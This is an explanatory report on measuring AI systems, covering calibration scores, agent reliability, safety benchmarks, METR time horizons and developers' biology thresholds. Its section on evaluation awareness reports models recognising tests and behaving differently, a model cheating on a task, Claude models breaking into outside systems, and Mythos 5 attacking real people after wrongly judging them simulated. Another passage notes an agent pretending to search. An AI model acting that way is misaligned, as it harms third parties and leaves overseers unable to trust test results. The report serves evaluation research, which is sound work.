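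The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids the grouping problem and rewards honest reporting, because a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But it also reflects how often the model is right. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time gets 0.1875, while a calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50% gets 0.25. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore means little.

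### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, an evaluator gives up the single confidence figure and asks for a set of answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate. For multiple-choice questions it works like this:

1. Take *n* questions with known answers. For each, record the score *s* = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Choose a tolerable error rate α, say 10%. Sort the scores from low to high and let *q* be the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 90th.
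3. For a new question, return every option whose score is at most *q*. If *q* is 0.85, that means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

The coverage guarantee is:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, though its sets will be larger. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same source in no particular order. A regulator who checks a medical model on exam questions therefore has no guarantee for the questions that patients ask. The 90% is also an average, so coverage could be 99% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

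### How well current models know their limits

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the blind guesser's 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. No calibrated model should score much above 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration, but a score of 0.2 could come from a calibrated model that found the questions hard. The scoring rules matter too. The researchers counted a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, and many refusals came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so a copyright policy affected the calibration score.

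Equally accurate models can differ greatly in calibration. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, the models in second and third place got 46.5% and 46.4% right, with calibration errors of 20 and 51 respectively. Scale Labs squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so these figures are not comparable with an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps without squaring them. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 20 points, the ECE is 10 and Scale Labs' measure is about 14. The question set probably also makes models look overconfident, since contributors could generally submit only questions that several leading models had got wrong.

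Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test of calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. Removing problems that were already solved or had no clear answer left 87. The model's average confidence was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

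The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89% and two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. The design partly explains its overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it expects to solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it underestimates. But the attempts ran for nearly three weeks with several copies of the model working in parallel, so its success rate in one or two sessions might have been even lower.

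### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as changing a flight booking, and an overconfident agent may act when it should ask. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering to define twelve measures of reliability, three of which concern confidence.

| Group | What the measures record |
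|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to set rules, and how severe its violations are |

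The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions and afterwards rated its confidence from 0 to 100. They also reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is based on an earlier round with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. It recommends that NIST make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability, and that evaluators record an agent's confidence, which the draft did not mention.

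The researchers tried to make the measures independent of accuracy. Outcome consistency on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always succeeds. Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. One always fails the same fifth of the tasks, so its consistency is 1 and its operator can avoid giving it those tasks. The other fails every task one time in five, so its consistency is 0.36 and its operator can't predict which runs will fail. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

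Calibration depends more on accuracy than this design suggests. If an agent always states 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 20% to 80% raises its calibration score (1 minus the ECE) from 0.3 to 0.9, even though it is no better at judging when it is wrong. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, also has the lowest calibration score, 0.36. The agent with the highest score, 0.93, is 74.6% accurate. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models while discrimination on GAIA has not. Some of that improvement may just be the result of accuracy rising closer to confidence that was already high.

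The study also shows how easily such scores can be wrong. In the preprint, a mistake in the consistency formula gave a task with four successes in five runs a score of 0 instead of 0.36. Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs, because an agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 over five runs rather than 0. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file left in their working directory and from copies online. Wrong answer keys distort calibration scores in particular, because an agent that is confident and right then counts as overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, and predictability rose for almost all agents when Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks.

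### The case for a standard

Calibration has clear advantages as a common measure. Its formulas are well defined, and anyone with a set of questions and ordinary access to a model can apply them to the model's stated confidence without private data from the developer. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 25223. According to BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, it will define terms and set requirements for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems, which existing standards do not cover in detail. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the project at an early stage and gives its registration date as August 2024.

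A useful standard would have to specify which signal to use, the exact prompt, the number of runs, how to group answers, how to treat refusals and even how to score ties. Khaitan and colleagues count a tie as half in the AUROC, but the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts it as zero. The third model in the table of 100 answers would score 0.82 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second.

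With all of this fixed, two laboratories could check each other's figures, but the result would apply only to the kind of question tested. A model that always states 75% confidence has no calibration error on a test where it gets 75% right, but an error of 25 percentage points on a harder test where it gets half right. A standard would therefore work best if it covered a defined use, such as medical questions of a stated type, and required new tests when the model or the questions changed.

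Calibration is a poor measure of the dangers that governments worry about most. It can only be measured on questions that have right answers, whereas agreeing to help with a cyberattack is a behaviour. Good calibration could even help an attacker by showing which steps of a plan need checking. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" only to mean limiting the damage when an agent makes mistakes. They warn that an agent could score well on consistency, robustness and calibration and still work towards something its user does not want.

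## What a safety benchmark score does and does not show

Evaluators mostly use safety benchmarks to study harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or encouraging someone to harm themselves. A typical one consists of prompts that invite a chatbot to do something harmful, and the score is the share of unsafe responses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that they are an unreliable basis for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy.

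### What 210 benchmarks have in common

The researchers searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They discarded false matches and classified the benchmarks in batches, and a second author checked each classification. The team found no new kinds of practice after the first 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

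| Practice | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use fixed, predefined test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only for known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Use pass/fail rates as the main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges rather than conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
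| Specify which risks they cover and leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Stopping when nothing new turns up is a sound way to find the range of problems in a field, but it doesn't produce a random sample. Even in a random sample of 210, the 38% would have a margin of error of six or seven points. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. Their definition of safety includes fairness and privacy, so the percentages may not hold for tests of catastrophic risks.

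The 38% matters most for a common measure. If one team takes its definition of hate speech from a national law and another makes up its own, a 2% failure rate on one team's benchmark measures something different from a 2% failure rate on the other's. Grounding helps but is not enough, because two benchmarks based on different countries' laws can also use different definitions of hate speech.

### From an abstract harm to a percentage

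Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as a "proxy of a proxy". A benchmark on self-harm can illustrate the argument:

1. The evaluator wants to know how much harm a chatbot does to vulnerable people. This is the construct, and nobody can observe it directly before release.
2. The evaluator writes several hundred prompts, such as requests for methods of self-harm. These stand in for what distressed people would type.
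3. A grader labels each response safe or unsafe, and the evaluator reports the percentage. That number stands in for how the chatbot handled the prompts.
4. Readers take the percentage as a measure of the harm in step 1.

Each step can go wrong separately. Someone in distress may drop hints over twenty messages without asking directly. A curt refusal counts as safe even though it leaves the person without help. So cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

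To estimate how often a model fails in real use, researchers have multiplied its failure rate for each type of content by how often users ask for that content. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused test prompts at similar rates for sexual content (80.6%) and for violence and extremism (84.8%). But in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was between seven and eight times as common as violence and extremism. The estimated number of failures per 100,000 queries is therefore about 1,150 for sexual content and 120 for violence and extremism. This method assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the test prompts. It also counts every failure equally, so it estimates exposure rather than harm.

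Models with the same benchmark score can differ widely in estimated harm. In their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health ministry would need the burden estimates to decide which company to talk to first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs the failure rates. The estimates are rough because they rest on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice and on an automatic grader that agreed with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled responses.

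### AILuminate's common grade

With AILuminate, the industry consortium MLCommons tries to grade general-purpose chatbots on one scale. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the benchmark's developers included academics, civil society representatives and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They wrote a shared standard that specifies which responses count as violations. Many of the benchmarks in the review have no such standard.

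The standard covers twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or elections. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. A group of language models tuned for the task evaluates the responses. English and French versions exist, and Chinese and Hindi ones are in development.

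MLCommons gives a system one of five grades, overall and for each hazard, based on the share of its responses that are violating. Most grade boundaries depend on a reference rate, which comes from two readily available AI systems. The last column below uses an invented reference rate of 2%.

| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
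| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed the general test as version 1.0, although its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, refers to version 1.1, so anyone quoting a grade should give the version. The test covers only single exchanges and harmful content. A separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was at draft version 0.5. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions work on a standard for agents.

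### What a regulator can do with a relative grade

A regulator can use the grade to check whether a chatbot produces more violations than ordinary alternatives on the same prompts. That is enough for some decisions. For example, a school authority could reasonably refuse to buy any chatbot graded below Good.

The grade can't establish that a chatbot is safe enough, because it depends on how the chatbot compares with reference systems. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 0.8% of prompts. If the reference rate is 2%, its grade is Very Good. If MLCommons switched to better reference systems with a rate of 0.5%, the same chatbot would be graded Fair. Keeping the old reference systems would avoid this problem, but as chatbots improved, more of them would get the top grades and the scale would no longer separate them.

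With 12,000 prompts, grader errors matter much more than chance. The 95% confidence interval around a violation rate of 0.8% extends less than 0.2 percentage points either way. But if the graders wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses, a flawless chatbot would get about 60 violations, and an Excellent rating allows fewer than 12. MLCommons warns that automatic grading of subjective criteria adds noise. Messing found large disagreements between graders on AILuminate responses but didn't use the official graders, so a regulator would want the false-alarm rate of MLCommons' own graders.

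An overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.8% means 96 violations, which could be eight in each category or all 96 in weapons. If each category had 1,000 prompts, the chatbot in the second case would fail almost one weapons prompt in ten. Regulators should look at the hazard grades first, and they shouldn't assume that any grade holds against a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in standard use, and that every model tested did worse when evaluators tried to jailbreak it.

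### Training to the test

A valid test can stop being valid once developers have a reason to do well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in monetary policy in 1975, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies it to AI. One of the paper's examples of contamination is OpenAI's admission that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

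Running a benchmark does not normally change a model. For the results to influence a model, somebody has to train it on similar tasks or pick the version with the best score. Both are common, and neither requires any intention to cheat. But it goes too far to argue that AI is worse off than schools that teach to the test because benchmark results feed into what a model learns without a human in between.

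The usual defence against training on the test is to hide the questions, as MLCommons does and as NIST does in its new testing programme. This works well against memorisation, since a chatbot with 0.3% violations on the practice prompts and 1.5% on the hidden ones has probably learned the practice set. It works less well against training on the style of the test. If such training also makes a chatbot safer on new prompts, the improvement is partly real. But a chatbot can get the same score by refusing more often, and one that refused every request would have no violations. Hidden questions also become less useful over time, since a developer whose servers run the test could keep a copy of them.

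If evaluators also report how many harmless requests a chatbot refuses, a developer can't improve its safety score by making the chatbot refuse more of them without getting a worse result on the second measure. Gasser and colleagues call this approach metrics pluralism, and they oppose merging the measures into one score. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, because a single evaluator may come to depend on the companies it tests.

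The paper mainly proposes treating the decay of a test as information. An oversight body would regularly check whether each test still tracks the risk it was meant to track. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading systems getting nearly the same score, and benchmark gains that don't show up in real use. Every test would expire on a set date unless somebody revalidated it. This is more useful than just replacing each worn-out benchmark with a harder one, but a new test still breaks the series, which makes results harder to compare over time. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, as a laboratory does before it retires an instrument.

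### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 US regulators learned that Volkswagen had written software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run cleaner during them. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure doesn't show whether the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief. It also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If the model had the same thought in 90% of ordinary tasks, it could hardly use that thought to tell tests apart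 from real work.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2, an older model, transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 99–100% of the test transcripts and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. It recognised private tests as easily as public ones, mostly from cues such as exam-style questions, so keeping the questions private does not prevent a model from recognising a test. The model mentioned being tested much less often when it wasn't asked. Its reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test in 27% of cases on one group of alignment tests and 1% on another.

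Some Chinese models, like American ones, can recognize when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a finding by the lab Neo Research that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

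It is less clear how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which covers a single task, very tentative. Anthropic researchers had earlier suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

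In other cases, models have behaved worse because they thought the situation wasn't real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In a separate AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they used. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in reruns the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

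These results are compatible if a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise attacks, and one that thinks somebody is checking its honesty behaves honestly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) supports this explanation. It compares six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its results substantially, in opposite directions. The line peralice added also revealed the test's purpose.

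The result also counts against Yu and colleagues' suggestion that evaluators treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. These six models failed less often in use than in the tests.

So the 96% makes good results on alignment tests weaker evidence, because either training or test recognition could have produced them, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which of the two explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Bad results lose less of their value as evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

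Developers could reduce this doubt by measuring how awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that such awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that readers of Anthropic's report learn little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

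### Testing under realistic conditions

Another way to address models' ability to recognize tests is to make the tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next response. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

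The method also produces testable forecasts. The researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways before looking at data on its real use. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half across several releases, the simulations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates were less reliable. For one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

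A foreign regulator could not easily repeat the exercise, because the conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot get such data. WildChat is a public substitute, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Such forecasts are accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase in some kind of misbehaviour, but not to verify a developer's claim of a 20% improvement.

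Realistic conversations are also a poor way to find rare, disastrous failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators still have to provoke such failures with purpose-built tests, which current models are likely to recognise as tests.

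## Measuring dangerous capability: task length and developers' thresholds

A failure rate on a safety benchmark depends on the prompts behind it, so a government can't use it to judge how much more dangerous one model is than another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in a familiar unit, the time a person needs for the same work. Developers mostly use levels described in words, such as "could help a novice make a biological weapon". In Perrier's terms, those levels form only an ordinal scale.

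### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, so a model with a two-hour horizon may spend only minutes on a two-hour task.

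METR measures it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours make a four-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount every time the task length doubles.
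4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the fall in log-odds per doubling. The formula resembles NIST's mixed model, where the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty. But NIST estimates a question's difficulty from the AI models' results, while METR bases difficulty on human completion times, which give its scale a unit.

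Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and its log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling:

| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | 1.8 | 86% |
| 2.5 hours | 1.2 | 77% |
| 5 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 10 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 20 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 40 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be halved 2.3 times, to about a fifth of its length, which makes the 80% horizon about 2 hours. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

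A model's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, is a weak guide for a user with one particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The 2026 estimates

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

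| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would hardly notice a difference between the two models. The definition of the measurand should therefore specify the level of reliability, as well as the test setup.

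The heavy overlap between the intervals doesn't by itself show that the differences are due to chance. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, so a paired comparison of the kind Wang recommends could probably distinguish some of the models.

METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to the newsletter Tokenfeed. Only five of the 228 tasks are longer than 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the upper ends of this interval and of the one for Claude Opus 4.6 come from extending the curve beyond the data.

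METR released a new set of estimates in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them as evidence about AI research and development (R&D), and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

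### Sources of error in the horizon

The shortage of long tasks is the largest problem. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of long optimisation problems on which the model did very well, so a few tasks can change the result by hours.

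The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Long tasks rely on these estimates more than short ones do. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

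Some of these errors make the horizon too long, and others make it too short. A contractor who has never seen a program before takes longer than the engineer who maintains it, so a horizon measured against contractors overstates what a model could do in that engineer's job. When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are also likely to be too high. METR's very tentative correction for this noise would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%. But METR counts only the people who finished, and those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

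The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve that METR fits. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so failures there have a large effect on the fit. When METR recalculated the results as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, though the 50% figures remain inside the very wide intervals.

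The horizon also covers few kinds of work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with a clear criterion for success. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but quite different horizons, and the agents it tested did worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the horizons from another index of model performance, not from METR's tests. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a ten-hour horizon as ten hours of ordinary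 office work.

### How good a unit is an hour?

A model with a 12-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a 6-hour horizon. For that to be true, multiplying task length by a given factor would at least have to add the same amount of difficulty at any length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that it doesn't. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and used the results to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

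The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In METR's original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

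Similarly, a tape measure with badly printed centimetres gives the wrong height for a child but the right percentage growth, because the error cancels. It would not cancel if it changed along the tape, and the error in measuring task length could change in the same way. ErnestScribbler points out that better-qualified people may have attempted the harder tasks, and that only METR has the data to check.

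So the horizon is a real unit of task length and a rougher measure of ability. It is still more informative than a rank, because two laboratories whose results differ can state by what factor and then look for the cause.

### Biology thresholds at three companies

METR's task set contains no biology, and developers have not found a unit comparable to task length for measuring biological capability. Their safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds, describe levels of danger in words.

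The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), while Anthropic groups them with chemical weapons. The table shortens the documents' wording.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
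|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons | Tier 2: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Significant help for threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make novel weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | Tier 3: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can produce a regulated or novel one without human intervention | None in this version |
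| Evidence | Capability tests and expert assessment, weighed together | Tests with result levels fixed beforehand, then expert red-teaming (simulated misuse) and outside evaluations, weighed together | Early-warning tests with an alert level, then a fuller assessment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
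| What follows | At the lower threshold, filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model | No release until safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | A response plan, and a reasoned safety case before general release |

All three companies decide internally whether a model has crossed a threshold, and none has a score that settles the question. OpenAI says its verdict reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

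Other companies have done the same. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in 2025, as did OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies could not prove that the models were dangerous, but they could not rule it out either.

OpenAI has two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently. The first is meant to meet Californian and EU legal requirements and covers, among other things, incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. Readers told that an OpenAI model has reached a threshold therefore need to know which framework the threshold comes from.

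### Why a verdict doesn't carry over

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. It had already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

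A regulator can't tell from Anthropic's verdict, even if it is correct, where Mythos 5.2 would fall on OpenAI's scale. A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 3 if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a *known*, regulated agent from start to finish without human help. Such a model could stay below Anthropic's higher threshold because the agent is not new. Another model could cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Tier 3, which mentions "an expert". It might give an expert-backed team the last piece it needs for a novel weapon but be of little use to an expert working alone.

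The verdict "not novel weapons" has no counterpart in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which has only one threshold, concerning actors with modest resources. The verdict therefore can't be used to decide whether a model reaches that threshold.

The burden of proof also changes the answer. Suppose that a company's experts put the chance that a model has crossed a line at 30%. A company that asks whether the model has probably crossed it will report no, and a company that asks whether it can exclude a crossing will report yes. Both would be describing the same model and the same evidence. (Estimates of how likely an actual attack is are a further step.)

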